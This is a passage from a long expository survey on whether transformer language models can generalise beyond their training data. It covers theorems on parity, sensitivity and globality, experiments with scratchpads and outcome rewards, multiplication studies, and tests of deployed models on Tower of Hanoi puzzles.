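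The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, generalises this example. It considers a learner's accuracy on inputs it did not see in training, averaged over every possible way of labelling a finite set of inputs "yes" or "no". This average is exactly 50% for every learner, so a learner that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others.

The rules people care about are not a random sample of all possible rules, so theorists have asked which extra assumptions would make success outside the training data possible. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered a learner that gets labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the source it will face in the test. They examined three assumptions:

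- Inputs from the two sources look similar.
- Some single rule available to the learner is accurate on both sources.
- The correct answer to any given input is the same in both.

The third assumption holds when we train on 30-bit parity and test on 60-bit parity. But Ben-David and colleagues proved that if either the first or the second assumption is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even when the other two hold. The three-bit example lacks only similarity, and the learner still can't determine the label of 111, however many unlabelled copies it gets.

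More data is not always a practical solution. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect.

None of these theorems is specific to transformers, because the proofs use no facts about how the learner works. Like the Ingenia theorem, they apply equally to people, who often guess well because their expectations suit the world they live in. A transformer could do the same if its inductive bias were suitable, so a sceptic needs to know which of the rules that fit the data transformers tend to learn. The C-RASP guarantees establish this for an idealised learner. Other theorems deal more directly with gradient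 descent.

### Narrow valleys

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. We can picture it as the height of a landscape in which each weight is a direction, and gradient descent as a walk downhill. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that for some tasks the correct solutions lie at the bottom of extremely narrow valleys.

These are tasks with high sensitivity, which is the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, equal to the length of the string. Reporting the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at any length. The sensitivity of deciding whether ones are in the majority grows only as the square root of the length.

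Suppose a transformer computes parity, giving +1 for strings with an even number of 1s and −1 for the rest, and we move its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. For a wide network and long enough strings, the average squared change in the output is close to 1 or more. Replacing every output with 0 would also give a squared change of 1. If we move the weights less, it takes longer strings to produce a change this large, but no distance is small enough to prevent it at every length.

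The cause is layer normalisation, which lets a transformer represent parity with high confidence by magnifying a tiny difference between odd and even strings. A small change in the weights disrupts this magnification. Chiang and Cholak had noticed this fragility in their hand-built network, and Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer computing a highly sensitive function must have it.

They also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the valleys got steadily narrower as the strings got longer, but for the less sensitive tasks they barely changed. In another experiment, they labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random, trained transformers on 128 to 512 of them, and had the transformers label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the original random labellings, so the transformers were biased towards rules in which single bits matter less.

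This helps explain why parity models fail on longer strings. A model that ends up very close to a perfect solution can be right at 30 bits and wrong at 300, even if the perfect solution works at every length. But the theorem describes the loss landscape, and gradient descent may still reach a narrow valley. It did so in 39 runs on 25-bit parity, where the steepness rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also point out that their theorem concerns very long inputs and covers only encoders. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole string, whereas most language models process text from left to right.

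A bias against sensitive rules may be useful. Changing one word in a film review seldom turns praise into criticism, so a learner that expects single words to matter little will often be right. Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty for parity. When the model wrote a running answer, the valleys stayed wide even for inputs of around 300 bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, prove a complementary result, that simple rules have flat solutions, where small changes to the weights change the loss little. Any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the bits. A function is simple here if the sum has few terms and each subset is small. They built a transformer for such functions and showed that the steepness of the loss around it grows at most as the number of terms times the cube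 of the subset size. A learner that finds a solution at least as flat, with weights at least as small, is then guaranteed to do well on new strings from the same source.

For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the guarantee becomes meaningful at 8,192 training examples if some quantities in the formula are measured. If they are all derived mathematically, it takes about two billion examples, although only 1,048,576 such strings exist. For parity over the whole string, the bound grows exponentially with length when the model answers immediately, but only linearly when it uses a chain of thought. This supports the idea that transformers tend to learn simple rules, but the guarantee covers only the training distribution and doesn't extend to longer strings.

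### Tasks without partial clues

Gradient descent also gets stuck when the loss landscape is flat. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the learner has to discover which. If 50 of 100 bits count, there are about 10²⁹ possible subsets. A guess that includes only 49 of the 50 right bits predicts the parity no better than a coin toss.

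The learner therefore gets no signal that it is approaching the right subset. The gradient, averaged over many examples, is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and small numerical errors can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki proved that if those errors are as unhelpful as possible, no method that relies on such gradients can learn a randomly chosen subset within a certain polynomial number of steps. Their theorem covers finite training sets, whereas earlier ones assumed an unlimited supply of examples.

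This is a real limit on what can be learned, but it applies to nearly every neural network, not just transformers. It also depends on averaging over examples. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Kim and Suzuki note that even neural networks can therefore learn the task in polynomial time, in principle, if training handles examples individually.

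Abbe and colleagues seek a measure that would predict such failures for transformers on any task. Their "globality degree" is the smallest number of input positions that, together with how often each token occurs in the whole input, give a learner some clue to the answer. A clue counts if the information it carries shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the input length. For the hidden-subset task, the degree equals the size of the subset, as long as the subset contains at most half of all the bits. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as inputs grow.

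Their main example is the cycle task. The model receives a shuffled list of links between 2*n* points and must determine whether two of the points are connected. Half the time, the links form one large ring, with the two points on opposite sides. Otherwise they form two rings of *n* points each, with one of the two points in each. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

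A person can solve the task by following the links with a finger. But a transformer with 10 million parameters, answering without written steps, failed to learn it for *n* = 7 (14 points) in 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples. The training needed also rose steeply with *n* for models of 25 and 85 million parameters. On random networks of 24 points, a transformer soon got more than 80% right, but Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it used shortcuts, such as how many links each point had. That shortcut doesn't work on the rings, because every point has the same number of links.

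They proved the failure for a variant with either one ring or three. The proof covers polynomial-size transformers that start from random weights and follow the average gradient over all examples, with some added noise or rounding. The general claim is still a conjecture, and they expect exceptions. For instance, a positional encoding that marked which bits belong to a hidden subset would probably let a transformer learn that subset's parity.

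### Which written steps help

If the learner gets no clue until it has nearly the whole answer, one remedy is to split the problem into smaller steps. Kim and Suzuki split the hidden parity into a tree of pairs. If eight bits count, the model first writes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines those results into two, and then into one, for a total of seven steps. They proved that when training supplies the correct result of every step, a one-layer transformer can learn any such subset of bits in a single update.

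In that proof, the model builds each step on correct earlier steps. If it has to build on its own steps instead, it still needs only a logarithmic number of updates, provided it gets extra data for detecting unreliable steps. The transformer has a built-in component that computes the parity of two bits, so it only has to learn which two positions to combine. This makes the speed less surprising. It also means the model learns a fixed set of positions, and the theorem doesn't cover longer inputs.

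*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer with a chain of thought to solve ordinary parity. It also shows that a transformer trained on an easier task, telling whether the first and last symbols of a string match, can compute parity with no further training when it is run repeatedly on its own answers. This works because comparing two symbols is the same operation as finding the parity of two bits. Although the researchers worked out how to reuse the skill, the model solves a task it was never trained on.

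But written steps don't always help. Abbe and colleagues compare three kinds of "scratchpad", the space where a model writes its steps.

| Scratchpad | How training uses it | Learns the cycle task? | Works on longer paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | The model writes what it likes and gets feedback only on the final answer | No, by a proof for the three-ring variant and a conjecture in general | Does not arise |
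| Educated | The model learns to copy correct steps, such as the path from point to point | Yes | No |
| Inductive | The same, but each step can use only the question and the latest step | Yes | Yes |

The educated scratchpad works because each step has a low globality degree. To find the next point on a path, the model needs only the current point and one link. But a model that can see all its earlier steps may learn to rely on how many there are, which is why the model that had learned 6-step paths failed on 12-step ones. The inductive scratchpad hides the earlier steps and renumbers the positions, so the twelfth step looks the same to the model as the second.

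The same idea helps with addition. One version puts random gaps between the digits, and it let models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits add 18-digit numbers. Another inserts random tokens and shifts the two numbers along as it goes. It let models trained on 4-digit numbers add 26-digit numbers, but its input format is less natural.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers of reasoning models often reward correct final answers without prescribing the steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that this can be enough to teach a transformer to reason if some of the training problems are easy. The method can therefore work even though it resembles the agnostic scratchpad, which seems to suggest it would fail.

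In the task, the model reads the links of two separate chains, each with *n* points, in any order. Given a starting point, it must name the last point of the same chain. It can write any number of points along the way, and the attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably at every length in one pass, but a one-layer transformer can do it by following the links one at a time.

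The model starts with a slight preference for moving forwards along a link over moving backwards, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose it jumps 10% of the time and otherwise moves straight ahead. From three steps away, it reaches the end without jumping in 73% of attempts, so rewards favour moving forwards. From 60 steps away, it does so in only 0.2% of attempts. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward is nearly random and the model learns almost nothing from it.

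Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two theorems about this for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, training makes every step a forward step with probability as close to 1 as we like, in time that grows only as *n*². This holds from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training. The proof requires all the other examples to be hard, but experiments suggest this condition isn't necessary. If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after training for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

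To test generalisation, they trained models on chains of 12 points with starting points at most four steps from the end, then tested them at distances of up to 11 steps. The models solved every test example by following the chain. The experiment dropped several of the theorem's simplifying assumptions, but the input was the same length in training and testing, and each possible link was a single token. Because the chains were shuffled for each example, any link could appear near the end of a training chain. Training could therefore cover every individual step needed in testing, and only the number of consecutive steps was new.

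A less artificial experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small public language models. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and the models had to find the value of one variable. In the hardest problems, the longest chain of dependencies had 14 steps. The table gives accuracy on those problems after each kind of training.

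| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 steps only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 steps | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 steps | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on only the hardest problems did little better than guessing, which gets about 50%. Training on problems of up to nine steps worked far better, even though the test problems were all longer. Ran-Milo and colleagues add that training on only very simple problems also fails, and they haven't worked out how hard the problems need to be.

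Their positive theorem is compatible with the negative result about agnostic scratchpads. The cycle task has no easy examples, because the two points are always half a ring apart or in different rings, and the transformer in that proof starts from random weights with no preference for following links. The chain task includes easy examples, and its model starts with a preference for following links that rewards can strengthen. Whether feedback on final answers works can therefore depend on the mix of problems and on what the model could already do.

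### Bounds on error outside the training data

Several theorems from 2026 try to say how far a trained transformer's accuracy will fall as test data move away from training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, describe each written search for a solution by twelve numbers, including how deep the search goes and how often it backtracks. The distance *W* between two sets of problems is the smallest average amount by which these numbers must change to turn one set into the other. The difference in error rate is then at most

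*K* · *W* + 2ε,

where *K* measures how sharply the model's error can change with the twelve numbers, and ε allows for whatever they leave out.

The positional encoding affects *K*. With absolute encodings, which give each position its own label, the same piece of reasoning produces different attention scores if it appears later in the text. The rotating encodings in many language models depend only on the distance between tokens, so the scores stay the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that as the maximum text length grows, *K* shrinks with rotating encodings but not with absolute ones.

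Much of that conclusion comes from their assumptions. They assume that any change in the scores at a critical step sends the search down a wrong path, and that errors otherwise vary smoothly. In practice, a network might tolerate a small change. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and the rotating encoding did better in 25 of 27 matched pairs. They also argue that searches much deeper than the number of layers cause errors that a wider network can't fix, but changing the format can help. When they split nested tool calls into separate model calls, the accuracy of eight public language models at a depth of eight rose from 1–15% to 43–99%.

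Other limits depend on how much computation a task needs. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) say that a transformer has captured a task if it can go from small problems to problems of any size *T* with a number of extra examples that grows only as log *T*. They proved that even infinitely wide transformers cannot capture tasks that need much more than *T*³ steps to solve in most cases. Under a further assumption, the limit falls to about *T*².

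In the paper's experiments, transformers captured sorting and some string matching, but not the task of finding the shortest path through a network. The bound doesn't rule out this task, so it doesn't explain the failure. The theory also leaves out chain of thought, which would give the model more computation on larger problems.

The most explicit failure is in a very small model. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed one attention layer trained by gradient descent to look up values. The prompt lists several items with a value for each, then repeats one of the items, and the model has to give that item's value. Each item is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. In training, the arrows come from a fixed set at right angles to one another.

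Deng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the model's error when it is tested on different arrows. If the new arrows are only slightly rotated, the error stays small. If they are at right angles to all the old ones, the model does no better than random guessing, because training never adjusted its weights for those directions and it pays equal attention to every item. The model can also fail on an arrow that is an equal blend of all the training arrows, which resembles each of them equally.

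This is a proved generalisation limit for a transformer trained by gradient descent, on a lookup task that people find trivial. The failure resembles what sceptics suspect happens with unfamiliar symbols. But the result depends on a single layer and on training data that leave some directions unexplored, and further training on the new arrows repairs the failure. Large models train on far more varied data, and nobody has shown that comparable gaps remain in them.

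### Who supplies the steps

Most of these barriers disappear when researchers change the training data, the feedback or the format. A theoretical reason to expect this is that written steps could imitate a Turing machine one move at a time, with each move depending on only a few tokens, as Abbe and colleagues point out. So training on suitable steps could, in principle, teach a model any task a computer can do in polynomial time.

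However, someone has to know the algorithm already to write those steps, so a sceptic can again object that a system that reasons would find them itself. To capture this objection, a theorem would have to show that a transformer can't find them. The result on rewards makes that harder to prove, since nobody showed those models which steps to write. The models did need easier versions of the problem, but anyone who proved a theorem about transformers trained without them would have to explain how people would manage without them, since children learn long division on small numbers first.

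## Experiments in which the training data are known

Many researchers study generalisation by experiment, because it is hard to prove theorems about ordinary gradient descent but easy to run it on a small network. They write a program that generates all the training data but leaves something out, such as a rule, a combination of familiar steps or a range of lengths. They then train a transformer from random weights and test it on what was left out. Because they know exactly what the training data contain, they can define "out of distribution" exactly. However, the models are small and are usually trained on only one narrow task.

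Even when experimenters control all the training data, a new combination of operations isn't always a new problem. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained three-layer transformers on sequences of simple string operations, such as sorting the letters or picking out the most common one. Sorting and then picking gives the same result as picking and then sorting, so a model that has learned one sequence can already answer the other. Models that answered without intermediate steps seemed to handle unseen sequences, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when every test sequence computed something new. Success on held-out combinations is therefore weak evidence of reasoning beyond the training data unless the experimenters rule out such overlap.

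### A rule with one entry missing

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a test on which prediction by similarity must fail. Two-layer transformers had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and are all updated at every time step. In the main version, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. An eight-entry table fully describes this rule, known as exclusive-or or three-bit parity.

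Gray hid one entry of the table. If the hidden pattern was 110, for example, the model got no feedback on any cell where 110 occurred. But it had to predict four time steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next, so a wrong value for the hidden entry caused errors one step later in cells where the model did get feedback. The seven visible entries alone don't determine the eighth, but Gray found that two time steps were enough to determine it in every sample tested.

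Interpolation, in Gray's sense, means predicting a new case from its similarity to known ones. The correct output for 110 is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit are 010, 100 and 111, and they all have the output 1, because flipping one bit always changes a parity. The three patterns that differ in two bits have the output 0, and the one that differs in all three has the output 1. Suppose each known pattern votes for its own output, with a weight of *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃ depending on how many bits differ. The wrong answer then leads the right one by

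3*w*₁ + *w*₃ − 3*w*₂.

If more similar patterns always get at least as much weight as less similar ones, this lead can't be negative, so the right answer can at best tie. Gray proved that several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests, always choose the wrong answer for the hidden entry.

After 50 passes through the training data, the transformers had succeeded in 8 of 80 runs, meaning that they reached at least 70% accuracy on the hidden entry. All eight successes came from two of the eight patterns. Gray then trained new models on the other six patterns for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. For four of those patterns, all ten runs succeeded, but only three did for 000 and four for 111. Inspection showed that two of the networks that reached 100% accuracy were computing exclusive-or.

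Luck is an unlikely explanation for the model's success on the single hidden entry. A random guess would be right half the time, but accuracy on that entry stayed near 0% until the model got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Gray also tested a rule with five-cell neighbourhoods and hid 8 of its 32 entries. All ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When the models predicted only one step ahead, the hidden entries had no visible effects, and accuracy was 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The proof that interpolation fails does not cover this larger rule.

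Random forests could read the hidden answer from the network's final layer with 94–100% accuracy, but couldn't get it from the input. The transformer had therefore built a representation that makes the answer easy to read, which is most of what solving the problem requires. A sceptic could object that the transformer still interpolates within that representation. But if building the representation counts as interpolation too, the claim that transformers can only interpolate no longer rules out much.

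The training method is also unusual, because Gray passed probabilities from one time step to the next instead of definite zeros and ones. A second experiment used ordinary next-token training. The model received five whole numbers and had to work out which two operations connected them. Its training data left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations. Accuracy averaged 41.8% across all choices of the missing pair, compared with 4.3% for the best interpolation method. Nobody has proved, though, that interpolation must fail on this task.

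Gray concludes that the transformer design is not limited to interpolation, but does not claim that any large language model learns unseen rules in this way. The experiments do not show whether ordinary text contains enough indirect evidence for a model to do so, or whether larger models will keep improving. Gray accepts that transformers often fail on longer inputs and often interpolate when that works.

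### When chain of thought breaks down

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The model writes the string produced by the first operation and then gives the final answer.

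The models answered every question correctly when the combination of operations had appeared in their training data, but only 0.01% when the same operations were combined in a new way. Models trained only on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four. Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or changed symbols in the question.

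Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two public language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on two-step problems, because results from small models trained only on letter puzzles may not apply to models trained on much of the internet. The table shows how often both the written step and the answer were correct.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100% | 100% |
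| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Operation absent from training | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.1% | 0.2% |

These results weaken the objection about size, but the training was still very narrow. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one format. That may well make a model less flexible. The test also doesn't show how the original models would have done if someone had explained the operations to them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in real language, the brittleness may be subtler and depend more on the task.

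Their design also made a wrong rule easy to learn. Two operations allow only four two-step combinations. In one test, the models trained on three of these and then had to perform the fourth, replacing the letters twice in a row. In the training data, every first-step replacement was followed by a move, so the rule "after a replacement, move the first letter" fit every example. The models got the first step right and then behaved as if the second operation were a move. This is a real failure, because they should have used the label that named the operation, but a wider variety of combinations would have made the label harder to ignore. Pruthi and colleagues found that models that write out their steps do steadily worse as the operations' positions and neighbours become less familiar.

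The models failed on unseen combinations but quickly learned them in a further round of training in which those combinations made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But so few examples could hardly have taught the operations from nothing, so the models probably already had most of what they needed.

The paper also proves an upper bound on a model's error that rises with the statistical distance between training and test problems. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so it doesn't show that models must fail. When the training and test problems have nothing in common, the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it gives no information.

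### Multiplication since 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment in which GPT-3 got 2% of four-digit by three-digit multiplications right. In *Faith and Fate*, they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 41,000 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, and on 142,000 problems about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy was almost perfect on new problems like those in training but collapsed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. For multiplication, they kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, to see whether a general method would emerge late, but none did.

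Their explanation was that transformers match parts of a calculation to parts they have already seen, which they call subgraph matching. They drew each calculation as a graph linking each partial result to the numbers it came from. In 7 × 49, for example, 63 comes from 7 and 9. Parts of the problems that GPT-3 got right had appeared in training more often than parts of the problems it got wrong. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written working with at least one mistake, which suggests that the model remembered some answers instead of calculating them. This is good evidence of pattern matching in GPT-3, but the link with training frequency is only a correlation, and practice on the parts of a problem should help any learner. The researchers also controlled only the fine-tuning data, not the text GPT-3 had learned from earlier.

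Dziri and colleagues also proved a version of the accumulating-errors argument in which a model can recover from mistakes. In this version, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong recovers with probability *c* at each later step. On long enough problems, accuracy can't stay above *c*/(*c* + ε). They assume that *c* is much smaller than ε, which puts this limit close to zero. But if a model made errors in 1% of steps and had a 50% chance of recovering at each step after an error, the limit would be 98%.

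Researchers have since found ways to teach transformers to multiply without written steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a method that first trains a model on examples with full written working, then removes a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remain. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, got 99% of the largest multiplications in that study right, while GPT-4 got none right even with written steps.

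Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated why ordinary training fails to teach transformers to multiply. In 12 × 34, the last digit of the answer comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. When both numbers have four digits, a middle digit of the answer can depend on ten or more of these single-digit products.

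A two-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way to multiply four-digit numbers soon learned the digits at either end of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones, and it got only about 1% of answers completely right. A twelve-layer network did no better, though Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%. Transformers seem to learn the digits of an answer partly independently. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also found this in transformers multiplying five-digit numbers by a single digit.

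The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written steps. Its first layer stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved them. The network also reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps, when training required it to predict the running total behind each digit, such as the 10 in the example.

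These successes overcome a limit on what transformers can learn, but Bai and colleagues tested the network only on numbers of the length it had trained on. Dziri and colleagues had also found a limit on how well transformers generalise, which has been harder to overcome. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), special formats and positional encodings typically let transformers do arithmetic on numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

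In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Wei then trained a 321-parameter network, which is not a transformer and applies one local rule repeatedly, on numbers of up to six bits. It multiplied every test pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits. Transformers with 6,625 parameters learned the individual steps perfectly on the same grid, but their accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers when they had to repeat those steps.

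The training data were therefore enough for a learner with the right inductive bias, which these transformers lacked. But the successful network can use only neighbouring cells, which are all this task requires. Wei's transformers were also more than 10,000 times smaller than GPT-2 Small, so their failure is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Why one success can outweigh many failures

The claim that transformers can only interpolate covers all transformers and all ways of training them, so one clean success is enough to refute it. Gray's exclusive-or experiment refutes it, at least if interpolation means prediction from similarity in the data as given. A failure shows only that one model failed after one kind of training. Another transformer, or the same one trained on different data, might succeed.

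In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) overcame a failure of this kind. Their eight-layer model learned artificial facts equivalent to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and had to combine them to give the year Barack's wife was born without first writing "Michelle". Its training included combinations of 95% of the facts, but presented the other 5% only on their own. With the usual training data, the model got almost no combinations of the 5% right, in line with earlier studies.

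They then added a second copy of each individual fact, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position where the second fact is used in a combined question. The model eventually got all the held-out combinations right, with the same architecture and no new combinations in training. The change worked only if the facts used in the training combinations also appeared in the new format. Without this control, someone might have attributed the model's earlier failures to its architecture rather than to the data.

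In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models handled new combinations better when they were rewarded for correct final outputs than when they were trained to imitate example outputs.

However, one success refutes only the strongest version of the sceptic's claim. Transformers may still interpolate in most cases, and the failures in these experiments are evidence that they often do. Failures are more informative when researchers vary the size, data, encoding and training method and still can't find a solution. But this evidence can change quickly. Multiplication seemed too hard for ordinary transformers when Bai and colleagues' twelve-layer network failed to learn it, but a two-layer network later learned it with a different training target.

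## Tests of deployed models

Results from a small transformer trained on one kind of puzzle may not apply to Claude or GPT-6, so much of the argument about limits depends on tests of the models that companies offer to the public. Some of these tests require an immediate answer, some allow a chain of thought, and some test a whole system, in which software around the model can keep notes, run programs, check the model's answers or call it thousands of times. A limit on immediate answers may disappear when the model can use a chain of thought, as it did for GPT-5 on 128-bit parity. A limit that remains even then may disappear when the model is part of a larger system.

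### Puzzles of increasing size

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known evidence for a limit on models that reason in writing. They gave these models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* discs takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

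On every puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzle grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi nearly every time but began to fail at eight discs, which takes 255 moves. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as they neared this collapse, although most were well under the length limit.

Slips at a steady rate would not produce this pattern. An eight-disc solution is about twice as long as a seven-disc one, so a model that solves 80% of seven-disc puzzles should solve about 64% of eight-disc ones. But as Marcus points out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude solved somewhat less than 80% at seven discs and almost none at eight. It also made its first mistake before move 50 on a 12-disc puzzle, though it got through more than 100 moves on a 10-disc one. The puzzle's size seems to have changed the model's approach from the start.

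The team then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the tower and checkers puzzles, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that this test was central to their argument and that they were not claiming that people have no limits. Marcus took the paper as support for his long-held view that neural networks fail outside their training distribution, but he conceded that many people also make mistakes on the tower with eight discs.

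The failure is more striking because the model was given the algorithm, but it is evidence only of a problem with execution. A model that can't follow 255 prescribed steps might still be able to work out a short solution to an unfamiliar problem.

### Output length and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, appeared the same month and argued that the design of the experiments had caused the failures. Each move takes about ten tokens to write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Lawsen also considers a limit of 100,000 tokens, which is enough for 13 discs but not 14.

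The token limit can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would fit the shrinking chains of thought, but it doesn't explain why a model would write out a list containing a wrong move.

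Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle is stronger. The larger versions used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The Apple team counted every attempt at these unsolvable versions as a failure. This doesn't explain all the failures, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The Apple team suggests that the web has few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs, so the training data may have contained few of them. This suggestion is the paper's most direct evidence on reasoning beyond the training data, but the team couldn't check it because they didn't know what the models were trained on.

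Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so writing a correct one is weak evidence that a model can reason about anything new. But a system that could run the program would have solved the puzzle.

### A million moves without an error

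In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model, and built a good deal around it:

- A program split the task so that each call to the model produced a single move.
- Every prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
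- The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.
- The program collected at least three answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other.
- It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was more likely to be confused when it wrote them.

The voting makes an enormous difference. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, all its wrong answers agree with one another, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes. The right answer then wins with probability

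1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers, requiring a three-vote lead for each move reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of getting every move right is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Discarding suspicious answers helped with the errors that were correlated, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

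A system built on a language model can therefore carry out a very long procedure, even if the model makes occasional mistakes. But the researchers supplied the strategy, to separate following instructions from having insights. They also made each call about equally hard, so the model never had to handle a longer problem than before. A sceptic could fairly say that the surrounding program kept track of the long procedure, which the models in the Apple experiment could not do. But the program is simple, and a model that can write and run code might produce something like it without help.

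### Losing count

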